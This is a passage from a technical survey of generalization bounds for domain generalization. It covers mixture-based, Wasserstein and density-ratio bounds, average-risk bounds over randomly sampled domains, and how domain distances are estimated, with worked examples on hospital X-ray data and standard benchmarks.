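The usual substitute is to treat each source in turn as the target. The analyst measures the distance from the held-out source to the nearest mixture of the others, and can also train on the others and test on the held-out source. Because the held-out source has labels, the test error also reflects any change in labels, which γ does not measure.

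Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the error on a held-out source by adding two terms to the error on the other sources. The first accounts for differences in how common each class is, and the second for differences in how each class looks. The first term is the size of the change in each class's share times the model's error on that class, summed over the classes. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, the share of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. If a model trained at NIH misses 20% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of other images, the term is 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The new frequencies actually raise the error by only 0.033, because the model sees fewer images without pneumonia and so raises fewer false alarms.

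Using a held-out source to estimate γ can give a value that is too high or too low. In the running example, each source is 0.4 from the other, so the estimate is 0.4, twice the true value. Held-out sources tend to overstate the gap when the target lies among the sources, because mixtures of the remaining sources include fewer distributions. If the target is instead uniform on [2, 3], the estimate is still 0.4, but the true value is 1.

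The largest held-out value gives a partial guarantee if the target arises in the same way as the sources, as when someone randomly picks six hospitals and then one of the six to be the target. By symmetry, the target's gap to the nearest mixture of the other five is larger than the gap of any of those five with probability at most 1/6. The held-out gaps are measured without the target, which can only make them larger because fewer mixtures are available. So with k sources, the target's γ exceeds the largest held-out value with probability at most 1/(k + 1). This doesn't account for errors in estimating the distances, and it doesn't apply to a company that trains on American hospitals and then sells abroad.

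Albuquerque and colleagues measured how much dropping one source can change accuracy on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections with five object classes. With Caltech-101 as the target, ordinary training on the other three collections gave 97.9% accuracy. Dropping either LabelMe or SUN changed this by less than one percentage point, while dropping VOC cut it to 84.7%. An analyst with only LabelMe and SUN could not have learned from them how much VOC would add. VOC is also the largest of the four collections, so part of the loss may come from having less training data.

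Their results on PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, show that source data can be a poor substitute for target data. They trained a network to recognise objects in the first three styles and tested it on sketches. It reached 65.0% when they used accuracy on the sketches to decide when to stop training, but 51.0% when they used only the loss on held-out images from the sources. Those images are a weaker test than a whole held-out source because they came from domains the network had trained on.

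A held-out source is also no longer unseen once it has been used to choose training settings. Sicilia and colleagues chose theirs by leaving out one source at a time, which kept the real target out of the process. Their scores on the held-out sources are optimistic, though, because they chose the settings to make those scores high.

### Targets outside the mixtures

Much of the later work keeps the set of mixtures and changes the distance or the conditions. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) propose to call data out-of-distribution only if they come from a domain farther than ε from every mixture. Their theorem adds 2ε for a target that is a mixture and γ + ε for any other target. For mixtures, this is looser than the corollary by Albuquerque and colleagues, which adds ε, although Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe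 their bound as tighter than earlier ones. The exact result for a mixture adds nothing. Their theorem also gives a smaller upper bound for a target just outside the mixtures than for one inside them.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained networks to tell birds from cats in images rotated by 0° and 60°, then tested them on other rotations. For small rotations, the error fell as the training set grew. For large ones, it stayed high and did not fall steadily. This fits the bounds, in which more source data shrink the sample term but don't change γ. But a mixture of images rotated by 0° and 60° contains no images rotated by 30°. Good results at 30° therefore show that a network can interpolate between its sources, and they can't be explained by the target being a mixture of those sources.

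*MADG* (2023) uses a distance based on the margin, a measure of how confident a classifier is in its prediction. As before, γ is 0 when the target is a mixture of the sources and can be positive otherwise. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the mixture argument from inputs to input-label pairs, so the distance also covers changes in class frequencies.

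*Moment Alignment* (2025) assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources, citing the fact that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result relies on choosing the Gaussians to fit the distribution. In domain generalization, the components are the distributions of whichever hospitals supplied data, and there may be only three.

Other researchers replace the HΔH-divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Yeom and colleagues prove that, for any mixture M of the sources,

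target risk ≤ Σ π_i · (risk on source i) + L · W(T, M)

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. This bound has no ε. In the example, the Wasserstein distance from the target to the even mixture of the two sources is 0.04. The loss has to be smooth, however, and the 0-1 loss jumps, so no finite L exists for it. If the loss needs a stretch of 0.1 to climb from 0 to 1, then L is 10 and the added term is 0.4.

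To make the distance trainable, they bound its version for a held-out source by the sum of a training loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter, so this inequality would hold whatever the value of the training loss. Their experiment on VLCS gives better evidence for the loss, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap between target error and source error.

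Another possible reference point is the Wasserstein barycentre of the sources, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to them. For the two sources in the example, weighted equally, it is the uniform distribution on [0.2, 1.2], which is the target. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) uses the barycentre in a guarantee for learning graphs from data. The guarantee takes the worst risk over all distributions within some radius of the barycentre and enlarges the radius by ω, the distance from the barycentre to the target. Like γ, ω is unknown without target data, and the paper suggests bounding it with side information, such as a few observations that resemble the target. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a ball around the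 source distribution, which helps only if the target falls inside the ball.

The remaining approach multiplies the source error, where the others only add to it. In *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) weight each source error by the density ratio and add a term for how often each source's labelling rule is wrong on the target. They note that the added term is intractable without target samples, and their own method treats the density ratio as a constant.

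The ratio is useful in the example if the sources are pooled first. Neither source covers the whole target, but the even mixture does, and no input is more than twice as likely under the target as under the mixture. Under covariate shift, the target error is therefore at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, the lowest of the bounds computed for this example. Again, the factor of 2 depends on the target, so it can't be determined from the sources alone.

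In their 2026 paper on Rademacher complexity, Wang and colleagues use a limit on this ratio to define a manageable problem. Their reference is the average of all domains that could occur, and they require the average density ratio between each domain and this reference to be at most some constant C. If the reference were the even mixture of the two sources, the average ratio would be 1.4 for the target and for each source, so by this measure the target would be no more unusual than the training domains. But the true reference includes unseen domains, so C also has to be assumed.

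## Bounding average risk when domains are drawn at random

Every bound in the last section contains a quantity that depends on one particular target. Another line of theory assumes that the sources and the target are independent draws from a single distribution over domains, and bounds the average error over new draws. These bounds have a term that shrinks as the number of source domains grows, in place of a distance between source and target.

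### Two levels of sampling

Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this setting in 2011, in work on kernel methods. Call the distribution over domains Q. Each source domain is a draw from Q, and each training example is a draw from its own source domain, so k sources with m examples each give mk training examples. The target is one more draw from Q. The average risk of a classifier is

R_Q(h) = E[ R_D(h) ], with D drawn from Q

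Q might represent all the hospitals that could buy some diagnostic software. The hospitals may differ in their images, their labeling, or both. A hospital that labels unusually is one of the possible draws from Q, so the bound needs no joint error λ.

The average risk is also the expected error on a single pooled distribution, sampled by picking a hospital at random and then an image from it. One image from each of 10,000 hospitals would give 10,000 independent draws from that distribution, so the ordinary single-distribution bound would apply. But 1,000 images from each of ten hospitals are not independent draws, because whatever is unusual about a hospital affects all of its images.

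### How far a few domains go

The simplest case is a classifier that someone chose before seeing any of the source domains, with so many examples from each that its error there is known exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the k domain errors, gives

R_Q(h) ≤ average error on the k domains + √( ln(1/δ) / (2k) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.71 with 3 domains and 0.12 with 100. It takes about 600 domains to bring it down to 0.05.

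The usual benchmarks have far fewer domains. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) used six of these benchmarks, and in each it held out one domain for testing and trained on the rest.

| Benchmark | Domains | Sources | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita | 4 | 3 | 0.71 |
| RotatedMNIST | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 9 | 0.41 |

With three domains, an inequality sharper than Hoeffding's would not help much. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes in three randomly drawn hospitals. If it were wrong on every image in 63% of all hospitals and right on every image in the rest, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing three hospitals where it makes no mistakes, so we can't rule out an average error of 0.63 at 95% confidence. With 100 hospitals and no mistakes, the same calculation gives 0.03, well below Hoeffding's 0.12.

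In the shifted-interval example with two sources, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.87 = 0.92, even if we pretend that the threshold of 0.45 was fixed in advance. The mixture bound was 0.25, but it used the true value of γ. Hoeffding's inequality would need 38 source domains to match the mixture bound.

### A bound for a trained classifier

Training picks a classifier because it does well on the source domains, so the bound has to hold for every classifier in H at once. Li and colleagues prove the following for a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the draw of domains and examples, every h in H satisfies

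R_Q(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad_mk + 2·Rad_k + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2mk) ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

R̂(h) is the average loss on all mk training examples. Rad_mk is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on those examples, and it accounts for overfitting to particular images. Rad_k is the same quantity on k examples, one from each domain. It accounts for overfitting to particular hospitals, and more images per hospital do not reduce it. The two square roots account for unlucky draws of examples and of domains. The theorem also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, but the proof never uses this, so the result holds for the 0-1 loss too.

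For 95% confidence, δ is 0.025, and the last term is 2.56 with 3 domains, 0.44 with 100, and 0.1 with about 2,000.

Rad_k is a bigger obstacle for neural networks. If the classifiers in H can label the k examples in every possible way, 2·Rad_k equals 1 under the 0-1 loss, and the bound is vacuous. For example, with data from 100 hospitals, the bound gives no guarantee for a network that can memorise random labels for 100 X-rays.

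Threshold classifiers do better, but still need many domains. With 100 hospitals, 1,000 images from each and a training error of 0.05, the standard estimate of Rademacher complexity for thresholds gives

0.05 + 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.44 = 0.83 (before rounding)

With 10,000 hospitals, the total is 0.14.

*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the bound for the expected gap between average risk and training error. Its domain-level term flips one coin per domain and measures how far a classifier in H can do badly on the domains that land heads and well on those that land tails. This term is never larger than the expected value of Rad_k, and can be smaller, because a classifier that can fit one odd image from each hospital may be unable to fail on a whole hospital.

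Their high-probability version is wrong, however. Its allowance for an unlucky draw shrinks as mk grows and has no part that depends on k alone. For example, a fixed classifier that is always right in half of all hospitals and always wrong in the other half has an average risk of 0.5. The complexity terms are zero because there is only one classifier. With three source hospitals, there is a one-in-eight chance that the classifier is right in all three, and the bound then tends to 0 as the number of images grows. With enough images, the bound therefore fails at least one time in eight, while a 95% guarantee can fail at most one time in twenty. The error arises because the proof treats all mk examples as independent. Wang and colleagues quote the same formula in their 2026 paper on Rademacher complexity, so the theorem of Li and colleagues is the better choice for computing numerical bounds.

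The domain-level terms predict that the best classifier for new domains is simpler than the best one for new images from known domains. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on features from a fixed pretrained network, where one setting controls complexity. On all six benchmarks, the best setting for an unseen domain gave the simpler classifier. On Terra Incognita, accuracy was 45.4% when they chose the setting on a held-out domain and 38.8% when they chose it on held-out images from the training domains. On VLCS, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy (80.4% and 80.5%). The results agree with the theory, but they test only the direction of the effect, not the size of any term.

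### Could another algorithm do better?

The need for many domains may be a weakness of ordinary training, which pools the sources and minimises the average error. Lower bounds address this possibility by showing what no algorithm can achieve.

Suppose there are 2k equally common kinds of hospital. Each kind produces only its own type of image, whose correct label was set by a coin flip. H contains a classifier that labels every type correctly. Data from k hospitals cover at most half of the types, and a learner can only guess on the rest. A new hospital is of an unseen kind at least half the time, so the average error is at least 1/4 for any algorithm. More images per hospital don't help, because each hospital's images are identical.

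Gouk and colleagues build their lower bound from this extreme case and its opposite, in which all domains are identical and every example is informative. For typical classes, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mk) + 1/√k, the same rate at which pooled training approaches the best classifier in H. They conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform pooled training, which would help explain why specialised methods have struggled to beat it on benchmarks.

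Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of training domains that any algorithm needs for a small excess error, and attribute the poor benchmark results to a lack of domains. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error on new distributions and shows that, under some conditions, minimising the average source error comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Minimising this average, as pooled training does, requires no estimate of the discrepancy between source and target.

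These are worst-case results. The lower bound depends on hospitals that have nothing in common, whereas real hospitals all photograph the same anatomy. A method that correctly uses how hospitals differ could beat pooled training on real data without contradicting these theorems. "Near optimal" also means close to the best classifier in H, which may have a high average risk.

### Domains that resemble each other

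Gouk and colleagues also consider the case where moving from one domain to any other changes the error of every classifier in H by at most σ. The expected gap between average risk and training error is then at most 2·Rad_mk + σ, however few domains there are. The bound again contains a distance term, σ, but here it is an assumption about all possible domains. This bound is tighter than the earlier one when there are few domains and looser when there are many.

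They give two cases in which σ is small. In the first, every domain contains the same groups of patients in different proportions. If children make up 20% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another, and the images within each group are alike at both hospitals, no classifier's error can differ by more than 0.1 between the two. In the second, H contains only classifiers that ignore the change in question, such as a rotation of the image. This has to hold for every classifier in H, so finding one that appears to ignore rotation in the training data is not enough.

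The density-ratio bound also applies to average risk. Under covariate shift, if the density ratio between any two domains is at most ρ, the average risk is at most ρ times the error on the sources. This bound has no 1/√k term, so one domain with enough data can suffice. In the shifted-interval example, ρ is infinite because each source contains inputs that never occur in the other.

Wang and colleagues replace these limits with a geometric approach that treats each domain as a point in a space where distance is measured by Wasserstein distance. They derive a domain-level confidence term that depends on two properties of the features a network extracts. The first is invariance, defined as 1/√(C − 1), where C is their upper bound on the average density ratio to the reference distribution. Invariance is about 1.6 when C = 1.4 and 10 when C = 1.01. The second is a lower bound K on the curvature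 of the feature space. For normally distributed features, K is 1 divided by the variance.

Together, both properties imply, by a standard inequality from this branch of geometry, that every domain lies within √(2 ln C / K) of the reference, which is 0.82 for C = 1.4 and K = 1. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, no domain's risk differs from the average by more than 0.82·L. When L is small, domain errors therefore vary much less than the 0-to-1 range that Hoeffding's inequality allows. This makes the 1/√k term smaller, but the term still shrinks at the same rate.

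However, a high curvature K means little without L. Dividing all the features by 10 cuts the distances to a tenth and raises K a hundredfold, but it also makes the same classifier's L ten times as large. Like C, K depends on unseen domains, so it has to be assumed.

### From the average to most domains

An average risk of 0.05 could mean a 5% error rate at every hospital, or no errors at 95% of hospitals and a 100% error rate at the rest. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

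Any bound on the average gives some protection. If the average risk is at most A, then at most a share A/t of domains can have an error above t, so with A = 0.05, no more than 20% of hospitals have an error above 0.25. Li and colleagues use a different inequality, due to Cantelli. With probability at least 1 − κ, the error on a new domain is at most

R_Q(h) + √( (1 − κ)/κ · V )

where V is the variance of the error across domains. If the standard deviation is 0.02 and κ is 0.05, this adds only 0.09. But V covers unseen domains too, and they replace it with its upper limit A. After that substitution, the inequality is never better than the simple one above. For A = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, it gives 0.50 instead of 0.25. Their theorem also prints A outside the square root, which gives smaller numbers that the proof does not support.

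Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains a learner needs for its classifier's error to stay within a tolerance τ, such as 0.3, on all but a small share of new domains.

Pooled training can select a classifier that exceeds the error tolerance on many domains. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which one classifier has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but this classifier exceeds the tolerance on half of all domains. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the classifier whose worst error on any training domain is smallest.

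The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which resembles the VC dimension with domains in place of inputs. For a tolerance τ and a margin α, H shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier in H has error below τ − α on every domain in the first part and above τ on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

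Suppose τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and let H be the threshold classifiers, with a correct threshold of 0.5. One domain is uniform on [0.4, 1.4] and the other on [−0.4, 0.6]. The threshold 0 has errors of 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the threshold 1 has errors of 0.5 and 0.1, and the threshold 0.5 has no error on either. Any threshold below 0.5 has error at most 0.1 on the first domain, and any threshold above 0.5 has error at most 0.1 on the second. No threshold therefore has a large error on both, so H cannot shatter the pair. H also cannot shatter any other two domains that are uniform on intervals of length 1 containing 0.5, so the dimension for that family is 1.

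Now let G be the dimension, and suppose that some classifier in H has an error comfortably below τ − α on every domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the chosen classifier exceeds τ is at most a constant times

( G · (ln k)² + ln(1/δ) ) / k

This bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/k, much faster than 1/√k, because it assumes that some classifier is good enough for every domain and counts only the domains where the error is too high. For a classifier fixed in advance that stays within the tolerance on all k sampled domains, the upper bound on the share of domains where it fails is about 3/k at 95% confidence. If it stays within the tolerance at all 59 sampled hospitals, for example, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than 5% of all hospitals.

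Their lower bound is (G + ln(1/δ))/k, again up to a constant, so it matches the upper bound except for the factor (ln k)². It needs a slightly stricter tolerance and a slightly larger family of domains, and without the extra domains it could be false. If the domains in a known family share no inputs, for instance, a learner may be able to pick the right classifier without any data. Dwork and colleagues therefore add, for each shattered domain, a counterpart that has flipped labels and is diluted with easy examples. A classifier that does well on a domain does badly on its counterpart, and a learner can't know which of the two exists until it has drawn one.

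The dimension is at most a constant times d · ln(1/α), where d is the VC dimension of H, and some families reach this limit. Any class that can be learned from a single distribution can therefore be learned across domains in this sense. The dimension can also be far smaller than d. For example, it is at most 1 if no classifier's error varies by more than α between domains, however rich H is. It therefore measures the difficulty of a collection of domains better than Rad_k does, but computing it for a neural network would require knowing every domain that could occur.

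### Examples per domain

The goal also determines how many examples are needed from each domain. One per domain is enough to bound the average risk if there are many domains, but not to bound the risk on most domains. With a single image from each hospital, a classifier that errs on 30% of images at every hospital looks the same as one that errs on 60% of images at half of the hospitals and none at the others. Dwork and colleagues need an accurate error estimate for every classifier on every training domain. The number of examples this takes is proportional to the VC dimension plus ln(k/δ), so it grows slowly with k.

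Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that the number of samples required falls in proportion to 1/k, down to a floor that depends on the VC dimension. The proof assumes that the classifier with the lowest pooled training error fits the domains at least as well, on average, as the classifiers that fit each domain best, but the opposite is true. If two hospitals label the same images in opposite ways, a separate classifier for each can have no training error, while any single classifier has an average error of 0.5. Zheng's bound for new domains also uses no distribution over domains and includes a distance between sources and targets, so it still depends on the unknown target.

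### Bounding the gap to a new domain

Dong, Gong and colleagues, in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, bound the probability that the source risk and the target risk differ by more than a chosen amount. The source domains may depend on each other, as hospitals in one chain do, provided that they are independent of the targets. On the target side, for a fixed classifier and the 0-1 loss, the probability that the target risk differs from the average risk by t or more is at most

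√( I / 2 ) / t

Here I is the mutual information between an example and its domain, which measures how much an image and its label reveal about which hospital they came from. This information is the sum of a covariate-shift term and a concept-shift term.

Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. If Q consists of two equally common hospitals that are this easy to tell apart, I is close to ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound is below 1 only for differences larger than 0.59. With ten such hospitals, it is never below 1. A harmless mark that identifies the hospital, such as a logo in the corner of the image, has the same effect, because I does not depend on whether the classifier uses it.

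### Targets from outside the distribution

These results apply only to targets drawn from Q. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that Q is hard to define because the space of all possible domains is infinite-dimensional, so they bound the risk on arbitrary targets instead. But mathematicians have standard ways to define distributions over distributions, and four of the same five researchers use one in the paper on Rademacher complexity.

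A more serious problem is that few collections of domains are random samples. Researchers chose the four styles in PACS because they look different, and the rotations in RotatedMNIST are evenly spaced. Hospitals that share data tend to be large teaching hospitals, so a rural clinic is not a random draw from the same population.

Sampling domains at random from a list makes the assumption true by design. A health ministry could pick 100 hospitals at random from its national register, collect labelled images from each and use them to test a finished model. The Hoeffding bound would then hold for the average risk over the register, with a margin of 0.12. It would not cover hospitals in other countries, or the same hospitals after they replace their scanners.

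## Choosing a distance and estimating it from samples

Computing a bound for a particular hospital requires estimating the distance in it, usually from two batches of unlabelled inputs, one from each domain. In domain generalization, the second batch can come from a held-out source or from the new hospital's first weeks with the software, before anyone has labelled its images.

Researchers have tried many distances, which differ in what they assume about the loss and in whether their estimates tend to come out too low or too high. Underestimating the distance can make a bound false, while overestimating it only makes the bound looser.

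### Comparing averages and comparing densities

Most of these distances belong to one of two families. The first family compares averages. Take a set F of functions of the input and find the one whose average differs most between the domains:

d_F(S, T) = max | E_S[f] − E_T[f] |, over all f in F

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's means under two distributions, over all functions in a set F. If F contains every function with values 0 and 1, the distance is the total variation. If F contains only the functions that equal 1 where two classifiers in the hypothesis class H disagree and 0 elsewhere, it is half the HΔH-divergence. The Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) use functions that change gradually with the input.

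Under covariate shift, a bound follows in one step. Let e_h(x) be the probability that h mislabels the input x, which is then the same in both domains. The error of h on a domain is the average of e_h there, so if e_h belongs to F,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_F(S, T)

The assumption about the loss is therefore that e_h belongs to F. A larger F makes this more likely to hold, but it also makes the distance larger and harder to estimate. *Estimating Certain Integral Probability Metric (IPM) is as Hard as Estimating under the IPM* (Liang, 2019) shows that for many choices of F, estimating the distance is not much easier than estimating the distributions themselves. With n samples, the error can shrink as 1/√n if the functions in F have about half as many derivatives as the input has dimensions. For 1,000 image features, that means about 500 derivatives, but the 0-1 loss is discontinuous, so it is not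 differentiable even once.

The second family compares densities using the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. Its members average some function of this ratio or take its maximum. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Total variation belongs to both families, as *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) points out.

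Nearly all published bounds add the distance to the sample term. In the table by Breitholtz and Johansson, 22 of the 25 bounds do so, and the other three multiply the sample term by a measure built on the density ratio. Suppose the sample term is 0.1, the added distance is 0.2 and the largest density ratio is 11. Adding the distance gives 0.3, and multiplying by the ratio gives 1.1. With 10,000 times as much data, the sample term falls to 0.001, and the results are 0.201 and 0.011. Enough source data can therefore offset the shift in a multiplicative bound, but it doesn't reduce the distance added in an additive one.

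### Class-based divergences

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the HΔH-divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. They take equally many unlabelled inputs from each domain, label the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, and train on the result. Suppose the classifier answers "target" on a set A of inputs. It is wrong on source inputs inside A and on target inputs outside A, so its error is

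err = ½ · ( S(A) + 1 − T(A) )

Rearranging gives T(A) − S(A) = 1 − 2 · err. The most accurate classifier finds the set on which the domains differ most. Since the definition of the divergence has a factor of 2, the estimate is

2 · (1 − 2 · err)

It is 0 if the classifier does no better than a coin flip and 2 if it is always right.

In the shifted-interval example, the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target on [0.2, 1.2]. A rule that classifies an input as target if it is at least 0.6 is wrong on 40% of the inputs from each domain, and no other threshold does better. An error of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.4, and half of that is the true value, 0.2.

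Suppose training of the domain classifier stops too early, with its threshold at 1.1. It never mistakes a source input for a target input, but it misses 90% of the target inputs, so its error is 0.45. The estimate is then 0.2, and half of it is 0.1, which is only half the true distance. For the learned classifier, whose source error is 0.05, the "bound" is 0.15, which still exceeds the true error of 0.05. But the theorem has to hold for every threshold the learned classifier could use, and the "bound" fails at 1.2, where the source error is 0.5 and the "bound" is 0.6, below the target error of 0.7.

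Because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, any incomplete search can likewise underestimate it. For thresholds on a line, a computer can sort the inputs and try every cut. For linear classifiers in many dimensions, Ben-David and colleagues note in the 2006 paper that even approximating the best error is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They instead minimise a smoother loss that lies above the error, and warn that the result gives no valid upper bound on the target error. For neural networks, gradient descent finds good domain classifiers, but there is no guarantee that they are the best. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rate every class-based bound in their table as intractable for neural networks.

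Even a perfect search can underestimate the divergence if it covers the wrong class. The bound needs the largest difference over disagreement sets, but the procedure above is often run with a domain classifier from H itself. Suppose the source is uniform on [0, 1], the target is uniform on [0.25, 0.75], and H consists of thresholds. The best single threshold separates the domains with an error of 0.375, which puts half the divergence at 0.25. The correct value is 0.5, because thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on all of the target and half of the source. If the correct threshold is 0.75 and the classifier's is 0.25, the source error is 0.5 and the target error is 1, but the single-threshold estimate gives a supposed bound of 0.75, which is below the target error. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a two-layer network with two hidden units can represent the disagreements of two linear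 classifiers, so it is the appropriate domain classifier when H is linear.

The estimate also depends on which inputs are used to measure the classifier's error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains a linear classifier or a deeper network on one part of the pooled inputs and measures its error on the rest. Memorising the training inputs does not lower this held-out error, so it is a fair estimate of how well that classifier separates the domains, but it underestimates the divergence whenever a better classifier exists. Error on the training inputs can instead overestimate the divergence. A large network can memorise which image came from which batch, giving a training error of 0 and an estimated divergence of 2 even if both batches came from the same hospital.

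Unequal batches can also distort the estimated distance if err is computed as the overall error rate. With 9,000 source images and 1,000 target images, a classifier that labels every image "source" has an overall error of 0.1, so the estimated distance is 1.6 although the classifier has learned nothing. The formula for err above avoids this by averaging the error rates on the two domains, which gives an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.

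On real data, even the low estimate can be too large to be useful. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news with biomedical abstracts, using about three million word-based features, and obtained 1.796. This corresponds to a domain classifier with an error of about 5%, and half of it is 0.90. In the study by Zech and colleagues, a network identified the hospital behind an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, which would make half the divergence at least 0.998. So for a rich class, an accurate value of the divergence is close to its maximum, and a low value may only mean that the domain classifier was weak. Later work gets around this problem by restricting the search to the one classifier in use and its possible critics.

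### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also an integral probability metric, where F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the example, every source input has to move 0.2 to the right, so the distance is 0.2.

That equals half the HΔH-divergence, but we can't add it to the source error to get a bound, because the 0-1 loss is discontinuous. Suppose the source is uniform on [0.4, 0.5], the target is uniform on [0.5, 0.6] and the correct threshold is 0.5. A classifier with its threshold at 0.6 classifies every source point correctly and every target point incorrectly. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, so adding it to the source error would give a supposed bound of 0.1 on a target error of 1. The distance also depends on the units of the input.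 If the device reports percentages instead of fractions, the distance in the shifted-interval example becomes 20, but no classifier's error changes.

A valid bound needs a loss that lies above the 0-1 loss and changes gradually. For the learned threshold of 0.45, let the loss be 1 between 0.45 and 0.5, where the classifier errs, and let it fall to 0 over a stretch of width w on each side. Its average on the source is 0.05 + w. It changes by 1/w per unit, so the shift adds 0.2/w. The bound is

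0.05 + w + 0.2/w

A steep loss with w = 0.1 gives 2.15, and the best choice, w ≈ 0.45, gives 0.94. The HΔH-divergence gave 0.25, and the true target error is still 0.05.

The bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) requires a loss that is convex, symmetric and bounded, obeys the triangle inequality, has the form |h(x) − f(x)|^q, and has a limited norm in a space of smooth functions. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) still includes the joint error λ in its bound. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) removes λ for predictors with a limited rate of change, leaving only a sampling-error term and the distance between the samples. This bound is calculated without target labels, so it can hold only if the set-up already restricts how target labels may differ from source labels.

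*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the extra loss on the target for models that minimise the average training loss. The bound is the rate of change times the Wasserstein distance, plus sample terms. The paper also gives an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance, so the dependence on the distance can't be improved in general.

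The obvious estimate of the Wasserstein distance, called the plug-in estimate, is the smallest average distance between paired points over all ways of pairing the two samples. It is too high on average, because F is so large that some function in it always reflects chance differences between the samples.

In many dimensions, the excess can be larger than the shift. For example, if two samples of 1,000 points both come from a standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions, the true distance is 0. Two random points are typically 11.8 apart, and a point's nearest neighbor in the other sample is usually about 9 away, so the plug-in estimate is about 9 or more. If we move one distribution by 5 units, the typical distance between points rises only from 11.8 to 12.8.

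Estimates of the Wasserstein distance improve very slowly with more data in high dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that for a distribution that fills d dimensions, the error, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and a sample of N points, shrinks as N^(−1/d). *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that no estimator can improve this rate in general. Halving the error takes 2^d times as many points, which is about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10^21 times as many in 70. The guarantee that *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* relies on similarly requires a constant times ε^(−(d+2)) samples for an accuracy of ε. For 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10^12 times the constant.

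The distance may be easier to estimate for real images than these figures suggest. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) reports that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data. If X-rays vary in only 20 or so independent ways, the relevant dimension is 20 rather than the number of pixels. Even then, halving the error would take about a million times as many images.

Overestimating the distance keeps the bound true, whereas the low estimate from a weak domain classifier can make it false. But a bound whose shift term is mostly sampling error gives little information about the shift. Chen and Xia found the same overestimation in their experiments and use an estimator that subtracts it, so their estimate can also fall below the true distance. The sample terms in Li, Mao and colleagues' bound shrink as 1/√n rather than at the N^(−1/d) rate, but the bound still contains the true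 distance, which the user has to supply.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD measures similarity between pairs of inputs with a function k, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by its width. If X and X′ are independent draws from the source and Y and Y′ from the target, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

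This is the average similarity within the domains minus the average similarity between them. The set F contains functions built from the kernel, each with a norm of at most 1, where the norm measures how sharply a function varies.

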